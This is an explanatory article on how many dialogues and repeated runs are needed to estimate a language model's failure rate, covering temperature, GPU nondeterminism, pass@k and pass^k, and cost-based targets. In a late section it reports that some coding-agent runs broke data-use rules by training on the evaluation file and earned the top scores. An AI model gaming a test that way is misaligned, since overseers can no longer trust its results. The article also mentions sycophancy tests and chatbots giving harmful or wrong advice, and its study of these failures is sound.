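# How many dialogues and how many repeated runs are needed to test a language model

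## Why the same dialogue can end differently each time

Companies build language models, which are computer programs that generate text, into systems that answer customers, change flight bookings and issue refunds. To find out how often such a system goes wrong, testers run many conversations with it and count the bad ones. The same customer with the same request can get a correct refund on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next, so the result is an estimate. The size of its error depends on how many conversations the testers ran and how they chose them.

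*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated shop and airline conversations to test models that can operate software tools. In one conversation, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she cannot have both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The conversation ends correctly only if the model records the return of the bottle, changes nothing else in the order database, and tells her both figures (54.04 for the return, 41.64 for the exchange).

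A *dialogue* is one complete exchange between a user and the system. Its fixed starting point is the *scenario*, which here consists of Mei's identity, goal and manner, the shop's rules, and the system's tools. A *run* is one dialogue generated from a scenario, and repeated runs start from the same scenario and settings. Here a second language model, the *simulated user*, plays Mei. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether a dialogue failed. Here it is a short program that compares the final database with the correct one and checks the replies for the two amounts.

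A *failure* is a dialogue that breaks a criterion the testers wrote down before the test, so the wording of the criterion affects which dialogues count as failures. Yao and colleagues note that their program would pass a dialogue in which the system issued the return without asking Mei to confirm it, although the shop's policy requires confirmation. The *failure rate* is the probability that a dialogue from a stated population of scenarios, such as all the return requests a shop expects, is a failure.

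### How a model draws its words

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

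Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy refund desk with only four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The probability of token *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score, the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads.

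| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1 this desk denies the request about once in 52 draws, so a tester who tried it ten times would have an 82% chance of never seeing a denial. At temperature 0.5 it denies the request less than once in a thousand draws. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software just takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

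### How one token changes the ending

Each token the model draws becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next scores. One different draw therefore changes the probabilities of everything after it, and in a dialogue it also affects the other party's replies. Suppose in one run the system opens by asking Mei which request matters more to her, while in another it offers to start with the exchange. The simulated user answers a different message in each run, the system looks up different records, and within a few turns the two runs are different conversations. If the system then records the exchange, the shop's rule blocks the return, and the dialogue fails whatever is said afterwards.

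Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced a split of this kind in a system that writes software. Two runs of the same model on the same programming task produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run turned to a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other to a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. For one of their models at temperature 1, the median position of the first difference was token 5. These tasks involved no customer, but a dialogue has the same loop of output, response and further output, and a second model also samples tokens on the user's side.

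### Four sources of variation

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a review of the statistics of model testing, divides the variation into four sources: sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. In Mei's scenario, sampling means that the system under test draws tokens at random. These draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed can reproduce a run exactly, but only if everything else is identical.

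The computing system is a separate matter, because small numerical differences can change the scores before any draw takes place.

The environment is everything the system responds to, including the simulated user, whose own model draws tokens at random. The database in *τ-bench* always responds to the same action in the same way, but in a live shop the stock and the time change, and connections can time out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using recorded tool responses or a frozen copy of the data to remove this source of variation.

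The last source of variation is the judge. A program that compares two databases gives the same result every time, but a language model that reads transcripts may not. The judge's variation is purely measurement error because customers never interact with the judge, but a test should capture variation in the system's own replies, which customers will also experience.

Testers can separate the sources of variation by holding some of them fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for systems that work with images and tools, includes three complete reruns and, separately, three passes of the judge over the same stored transcripts. Success rates varied by roughly one percentage point in both cases, although three repeats give only a crude measure of the spread. The balance between sources may differ in other tests. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026),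 two runs of the same set-up led to the same verdict in 117 of 148 cases, and the researchers traced most of the disagreement to differences in the conversation, which judging the same transcripts again would not have revealed.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the text can still differ between runs, partly because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and the total of 1,238 rounds to 1,240. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a model computes its scores from an enormous number of such additions.

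Something must still change the order of the additions from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a different explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit, which would not happen if threads finishing in random order caused the variation. They attributed the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together because this is faster, and the GPU's routines divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.

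A measurement from November 2026 supports the batching account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 token choices three times, twice with each input alone and once in batches of 32. The two runs with inputs alone gave the same results. Batching changed the top token at 62 steps (0.19%), and at each of these the two highest scores had been almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report one answer with such a near-tie, in which the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

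Even a flip rate of 0.19% per step can affect many replies, because each reply contains many steps. If flips occurred independently at that rate, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one. Before Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty retrained a model to make near-ties rarer, 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one place between the single and the batched condition.

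The effect also appears in large models. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0, and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses matched. Only whoever runs the server can make this change. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

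A quick check for repeatability can also mislead. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model when the input was 512 tokens long, but when it was 384 tokens long, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about half of the steps. A tester who repeated only 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

Testers may not be able to make a hosted model's output deterministic. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns in its programming reference that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". Some of its newer models don't let testers set the temperature at all. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many model providers. The model marketplace OpenRouter lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.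 According to *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026), temperature control is needed for reproducible results from models that serve as judges, but does not guarantee them.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it may be the wrong setting for a test. One coding model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, and its results still varied between runs at temperature 0. If customers will use the system at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 doesn't measure the performance they will get.

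### A run as a biased coin toss

Nobody can predict how a particular run will end, so each run can be treated as the toss of a biased coin. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by giving each input a fixed but unknown probability of producing the behaviour being tested. Suppose the system fails Mei's scenario 30% of the time. It passes a single run 70% of the time, so one clean run is little evidence that it handles the scenario reliably. Even five clean runs in a row would happen about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The failure rate for a population of scenarios is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how common each scenario is.

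The simplest calculations also assume *independence*, meaning that knowing how one dialogue ended does not change the probabilities for another. Fifty scenarios picked at random from the population and run once each come close to this, but ten scenarios run five times each do not. If Mei's request is unusually hard for the system, her five runs will tend to fail together, so they give less information about other customers than five separate scenarios would. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple coin-toss model predicts, especially for systems that use tools.

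Now suppose testers run 50 independent dialogues and 42 succeed. The observed success rate is 84%, but another 50 dialogues from the same population would probably give a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance in sampling produces. For a proportion p from n independent dialogues it is approximately

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

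which here gives sqrt(0.84 × 0.16 / 50) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. The failure rate of 16% has the same standard error, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. Precision is expensive: since n sits under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many dialogues, 200 in this case.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error, using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which puts the success rate between about 74% and 94%, and the failure rate between about 6% and 26%. This does not mean that this particular range has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

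Fifty dialogues are also too few to use this version of the formula safely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. If all 50 dialogues succeed, p equals 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 50 successes don't prove that the system never fails.

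## Deciding what to count and what failure rate is acceptable

Before running any dialogues, testers need to choose what unit to count, what claim they want to make and what failure rate they can accept. Changing any of these can turn a good result into a bad one even if the system stays the same.

### Turns, dialogues and users

A *turn* is one message from the user together with the system's reply. Suppose each turn independently has a 1% chance of containing an error. A ten-turn dialogue has a 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% chance of containing no errors, so it has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. For a twenty-turn dialogue, the chance of at least one error is 18.2%. Testers who report a failure rate per dialogue should therefore also report how long the dialogues were.

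Turns are rarely independent, because each reply affects the ones after it. When errors cluster in the same dialogues, fewer dialogues fail for the same number of bad turns. With an average error rate of 1% per turn, the share of ten-turn dialogues that fail can be anywhere from 1% to 10%. It is 1% if those dialogues go wrong at every turn and the others never do, and 10% if no dialogue contains more than one error.

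Testing only opening messages can be even less accurate, because errors may become more likely later in a dialogue. If the first turn fails 1% of the time and the chance rises by one percentage point with each further turn, 43% of ten-turn dialogues contain an error.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a build-up of this kind. The researchers simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and a language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores rose as the conversations went on. The researchers then took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unedited continuation,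 and the difference was still detectable five turns later. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the scores don't measure how often ordinary users meet them, but the experiment is good evidence that one bad reply makes the next more likely.

The dialogue is usually the better unit to count because the customer's outcome depends on the whole exchange. Mei loses nothing if the system misstates her refund and corrects itself before she decides, but she does lose out if it records the wrong return, even if every reply is polite. A later correction cannot undo some other failures, such as dangerous medical advice that the user may already have followed. The written criterion should therefore state whether one bad turn fails the dialogue or only the final outcome counts.

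Even the dialogue can be too small a unit if the system remembers earlier conversations, or if people return several times with the same problem. Testers may then need to count users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did.

### The average failure rate

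Most tests are designed to estimate the average failure rate over a population of scenarios, which a company can use to predict how many dialogues will go wrong. This rate depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the system. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks, on which a system succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. The system succeeds 35% of the time overall if three quarters of requests are for the harder task, and 65% of the time if three quarters are for the easier one.

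Rates also differ widely between subjects in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for this, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A test with mostly programming questions would give a misleadingly low rate for a companionship app.

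Some tests use difficult scenarios on purpose. On a set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time. Developers can use the 9% failure rate to compare versions, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets do not represent ordinary traffic.

### Reliability on the same scenario

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Repeated runs reveal the difference, and testers summarise the results with two measures.

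*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a scenario succeeds. It suits tasks such as programming, where a developer can generate several answers and use automatic checks to find one that works. *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where a second attempt may come too late to prevent damage. Both are averaged over scenarios.

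If a scenario has c successes in n runs, the estimates for that scenario are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero if b is larger than a. The testers need at least k runs of each scenario.

Suppose 8 of 10 runs succeed and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three runs, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.467. Only two runs failed, so every group of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 1.

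Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.8³ = 0.512. This method gives too high a figure on average, because it treats the same successful run as if it could occur two or three times in a group. For example, a system that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it gets no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rates gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.375 when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The formula above gives 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25 with the same weights. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the pass@k formula, found that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k consistently gives too low a figure.

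A system that fails 10% of the time on every scenario has the same average failure rate across scenarios as one that always fails on 10% of them and never on the rest.

| | Fails 10% of runs on every scenario | Fails every run on 10% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 divided by average success rate | 0.66 | 1.00 |

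The ratio in the last row comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages. *SEATauBench* uses it with k = 3 to separate consistency from average success. A ratio of 1 means that the system gets the same result on each scenario in every run. A system that always fails on half its scenarios and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the system is good.

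Testers need to calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu warn that applying the formula to the pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity. Here it would give 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for both systems and hide the difference between them.

Some customers are worse off with the second system despite its higher pass^5, because it will fail on their request however often they try, whereas the first usually succeeds if they ask again. The company may still find the second system easier to manage, because staff can take over the scenarios it always gets wrong. A customer who makes one request faces a 10% average risk of failure with either system. pass^k matters most when the same request keeps coming back, for example when hundreds of customers want the same kind of return and the shop needs to treat them all correctly. Real systems fall between these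 two extremes. One coding system tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in all five runs.

### The chance of at least one failure

For some failures, even one case would be serious. If each dialogue fails independently with probability p, all N dialogues succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

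A failure with an average rate of one in a million dialogues has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million dialogues. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate would have to be under about one in 19.5 million.

Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A test of 1,000 dialogues has only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million dialogues, even if its scenarios match real use exactly.

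When the failure probabilities of the individual dialogues differ, Jones and colleagues multiply the separate chances of success:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

The simpler formula with the average p is correct for N random draws from a large population, but its result can be too low for a known list of dialogues. If the system always fails on the request of one customer in a list of 100 and never fails on the other 99, at least one failure is certain, but the formula gives a 63% chance using the average failure rate of 1%.

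Both formulas also assume that dialogues fail independently. A wrong price in a shared database breaks this assumption, because it can cause hundreds of failures in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year.

### Deriving a target rate from cost

If a company can put a price on a failure, it can work backwards to an acceptable rate. The expected loss is the number of dialogues times the failure rate times the average cost of a failure, so

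target failure rate = tolerable loss / (number of dialogues × cost per failure)

Suppose a company expects one million dialogues a month, loses $5,000 per failure and can tolerate losing $50,000 a month. The highest failure rate it can accept is 50,000 / (1,000,000 × 5,000) = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 dialogues. A tester would need about 300,000 dialogues without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

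This target allows an average of ten failures a month. If failures are independent, the company will have more than ten, and so exceed its 50,000-dollar limit, in about 42% of months. To stay within the limit in 95% of months, it must average no more than about 6.2 failures a month, which means a target of roughly one in 160,000.

The cost per failure is often the least certain number in the calculation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02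 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the type of chatbot, so the case is evidence of what a wrong answer can cost, not of how often language models give one. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Courts to Companies* (2026), traces the legal exposure of companies that use language models to this ruling.

At 812 dollars per failure, a company with the same volume and a limit of 50,000 Canadian dollars could accept one failure in about 16,000. But the award excludes the staff time Air Canada spent on months of emails and a legal defence, as well as any customers it lost through the publicity. Most customers who receive a wrong answer never bring a claim, though. The formula should therefore use the average cost over all failures, including unreported ones.

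### Separate targets for minor and severe failures

A single target failure rate works only if all failures cost about the same. In the invented budget below, a company with a million dialogues a month divides its tolerable loss of $50,000 among three classes of failure.

| Class of failure | Cost of each | Monthly budget | Failures allowed | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has to ask again | $2 | $20,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
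| Wrong refund | $200 | $10,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Legal dispute | $5,000 | $20,000 | 4 | 1 in 250,000 |

Together these targets allow an overall failure rate of 1.0054%. If the number of legal disputes doubled to eight, the company would lose another 20,000 dollars, but the overall rate would rise only to 1.0058%, a change that no test of the overall rate would detect.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. They point out that a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average. They therefore treat any worsening of safety as a separate constraint. Aviation has long worked this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

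For harms that have no sensible price, such as encouraging a suicidal user, a company can set a limit on the chance of even one case in a year, using the formula for at least one failure. Such a target is difficult to check against experience elsewhere. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the number of conversations in which AI systems encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, and found no public source with complete data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, contained 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But such reports include only the cases that somebody noticed, and they don't give the total number of dialogues, which is needed to calculate a rate.

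Better figures exist for how often sensitive dialogues occur. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Both rates are approximate, because a language model classified the conversations and a first filter missed roughly a tenth of the relevant ones.

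Knowing how common a type of dialogue is makes a strict target easier to test. Suppose a company accepts harmful advice to severely vulnerable users in one of every 100,000 dialogues overall, and one dialogue in 300 involves such a user. That means an acceptable failure rate of 0.3% in dialogues with these users. If the testers draw all their scenarios from this group, about 1,000 dialogues without a failure would support the target, compared with 300,000 drawn from all traffic.

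## How much repeated runs differ in practice

Several research groups have repeated identical tests to measure how much the average failure rate changes and how often individual scenarios switch between success and failure. In the dialogue tests, roughly a quarter of the scenarios switched between two runs, while the average usually changed by only a few percentage points.

### Repeated dialogues

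*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated dialogues in the most detail. Its test measures how language models respond to social pressure. In one scenario, a user who is anxious about a performance review keeps pressing the model to justify manipulated test data. Each dialogue has five user messages and five replies. Some scenarios test for sycophancy (agreement or praise that the evidence does not support), and others test whether the model acknowledges feelings the user has shared. A judge model reads the whole dialogue and passes or fails it.

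The researchers ran 100 scenarios about sycophancy and 100 about feelings three times on each of three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3). Each combination of scenario and model gave three pairs of runs to compare, or 1,800 pairs in total. One run passed and the other failed in 29% of the sycophancy pairs and 23% of the pairs about feelings. Depending on the model, all three runs got the same verdict in only 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios and in 52% to 83% of the scenarios about feelings.

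The averages were steadier. Each model's sycophancy failure rate varied by 3 to 5 points across the three runs, and its failure rate on feelings by 4 to 11 points. The three models ranked in the same order in every run. DeepSeek's failure rate on feelings varied the most, at 11%, 15% and 22% in the three runs.

Two dialogues can get the same verdict and still be very different, so the researchers had another language model read both transcripts in each pair and classify the difference.

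| Class | What differs between the two runs | Sycophancy | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent or surface drift | Wording, small examples or the order of events | 27% | 14% |
| Trajectory drift | The facts and requests that come up, but not the behaviour under test | 35% | 62% |
| Outcome drift | The behaviour under test | 38% | 24% |

Only 2% of all pairs were convergent, meaning they were essentially the same conversation in different words. The auditing model attributed 69% of the differences to the simulated user, 21% to the system under test and 10% to both. Real customers also vary in what they mention and when, so a test should include some of this variation, but the amount depends on the simulator.

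The auditor and the judge often disagreed about which pairs had changed. Among sycophancy pairs that the auditor classed as outcome drift, the judge's verdict changed in only 37%. It also changed in 25% of the pairs where the auditor saw no difference in the relevant behaviour. Some of these dialogues were probably close to the line between passing and failing. The judge may also have been inconsistent, but it scored each dialogue only once, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

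The *FIGS* scenarios are also harder than ordinary conversations. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. A system that handles nearly all its dialogues correctly would have fewer verdicts that could change from one run to the next.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test. The model plays a person with a long profile, and the testers check whether its actions fit a particular trait. For example, a model playing a vegan has to turn down an assistant that keeps suggesting salmon for dinner. The researchers ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three times on 2,460 tasks, which included questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop programs. Two runs of the same model on the same type of task differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average, and by 4.7 points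 at most.

Individual tasks gave the same result in 74.3% to 92.0% of the pairs of runs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because a model that passes most tasks will often pass the same task twice. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. GPT-6 Sol passed 71.9% of the chat tasks, so two unrelated sets of results with that pass rate would agree on 0.719² + 0.281² = 59.6% of tasks. Its kappa for chat was 0.46, which means its results agreed on about 78% of tasks. GPT-6 Luna's kappa for chat was 0.47. For websites and desktop programs, the two models had kappas between 0.63 and 0.75.

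Huang and colleagues link the lower agreement in chat to the unpredictable conversation partner. The scoring method may also contribute, because a language model judges the free-text chats while programs check most of the other tasks.

These figures imply that GPT-6 Sol would pass about 39% of the chat tasks it failed in the previous run, since (1 − 0.46) × 0.719 ≈ 0.39. If a developer made a change that had no effect and reran only the failed dialogues, more than a third would pass, and the change would seem to have fixed them. Rerunning the successful dialogues as well would correct this impression, because about 15% of those would fail.

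### Requests spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether results are less consistent in a dialogue than after a single message. It used 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, searching databases and solving arithmetic problems. The model received each instruction either all at once or from a simulated user who revealed at most one piece of it per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

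The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They scored each run from 0 to 100 and defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. On average, this gap was about 50 points in the dialogues, 112% larger than in the single-turn condition. The 90th percentile was only 16% lower in the dialogues, so the models could often still do the task but succeeded less consistently.

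In four of the six types of task, each answer was scored either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong). The usual percentile calculation then gives a gap of 100 if an instruction's ten runs include at least two successes and two failures, and a gap of 10 or less otherwise. An average gap of 50 points on these tasks therefore means that roughly half of the instructions had at least two successes and two failures.

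Lowering the temperature removed a much smaller share of the gap between repeated runs in dialogues than in single replies. When OpenAI's GPT-4o received the whole instruction in one message, the gap fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 points at temperature 0. In dialogues, lowering the temperature of both the model and the simulated user from 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 41.0 to 29.7 points. Small numerical differences remain at temperature 0, and a dialogue has more turns in which they can change the conversation.

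All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their figures should not be used as estimates for current systems. The effect of splitting a request also depends on the task. When Laban and Hayashi split a document for translation, each turn only added two sentences, and the average scores of the two models they tested did not fall. In the other tasks, a new piece of information could change the whole answer.

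### Coding tasks without a simulated user

Coding tests can show how much variation remains without a simulated user or a language model as judge, because the system works alone and automatic software tests decide whether it has succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results, and tested each combination at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

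In each set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A developer who ran the test once could have reported any of the ten. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably narrow the gap. With one scaffold, the model Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at temperature 0.6, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0.

Results on single tasks varied much more than overall scores. The system that averaged 34.4% per run solved 15.5% of tasks in all five of five runs and 52.9% in at least one of the five. It therefore solved 37.4% of tasks (52.9 − 15.5) in some runs but not others, although its ten overall scores all fell between 31.6% and 37.0%.

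A stronger system, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run and solved 27.1% of tasks in some of its five runs but not others. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that better systems are more consistent. Two systems are weak evidence for that, and the scaffold also seems to matter. With the other scaffold and at temperature 0, the same model solved 35.4% of tasks in an average run, and the share it solved at least once in five runs was 24.9 percentage points higher.

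In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task, in which coding systems had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each finished program by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148. They ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each, 312 runs in total.

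The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of the six combinations. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks would have cancelled much of this variation, but a team that tests a system on one task can only average over more runs.

Ten of the 312 runs also broke the rules on data use, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation. At that rate, a tester who made three runs would have only about a 9% chance of seeing a violation. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have chosen a program that broke the rules as the best.

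### Refusals of harmful requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful single-turn requests to four small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, to test whether they would refuse. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

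Part of this comes from the change in temperature. When only the seed varied, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.

Another part of the difference between runs comes from the judge. Larsen had two judge models label replies from two of the systems, and they agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that changed label was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. At temperature 0, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 7B, so even the figures for a fixed temperature partly reflect the judge's behaviour as well as the system's.

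Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the contrast is large. A tester who repeated only the self-harm requests would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly consistent.

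The share of scenarios whose verdict ever changes also grows with the number of runs, which makes Larsen's figures hard to compare with those from *FIGS*. Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses. Two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one refusal and one compliance 64% of the time. Testers who report how often verdicts change should therefore give the number of runs, or use the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which does not grow as they add runs.

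### Why the average moves less than the verdicts

When a scenario switches from failure to success, another often switches the other way, and the two changes cancel in the average. Suppose 25 of 100 verdicts change between two runs and each change is equally likely to go in either direction. The net change is then typically about √25 = 5 verdicts, or 5 percentage points. In general, if D is the share of scenarios whose verdict changes and n is the number of scenarios,

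typical change in the average = sqrt(D / n)

The table shows the result when a quarter of the verdicts change.

| Scenarios | Verdicts that change | Typical net change | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 11 points |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 5 points |
| 400 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 2,500 | 625 | 25 | 1 point |

The experiments fit this explanation well. GPT-6 Sol changed its result on about 22% of the 565 chat tasks in *AgentPersonaBench*, so its average should typically change by 2 points between runs. Pulipaka and colleagues made a similar calculation for *FIGS*, assuming that each scenario fails independently with its own probability, and found that the failure rates varied no more between runs than the calculation predicted.

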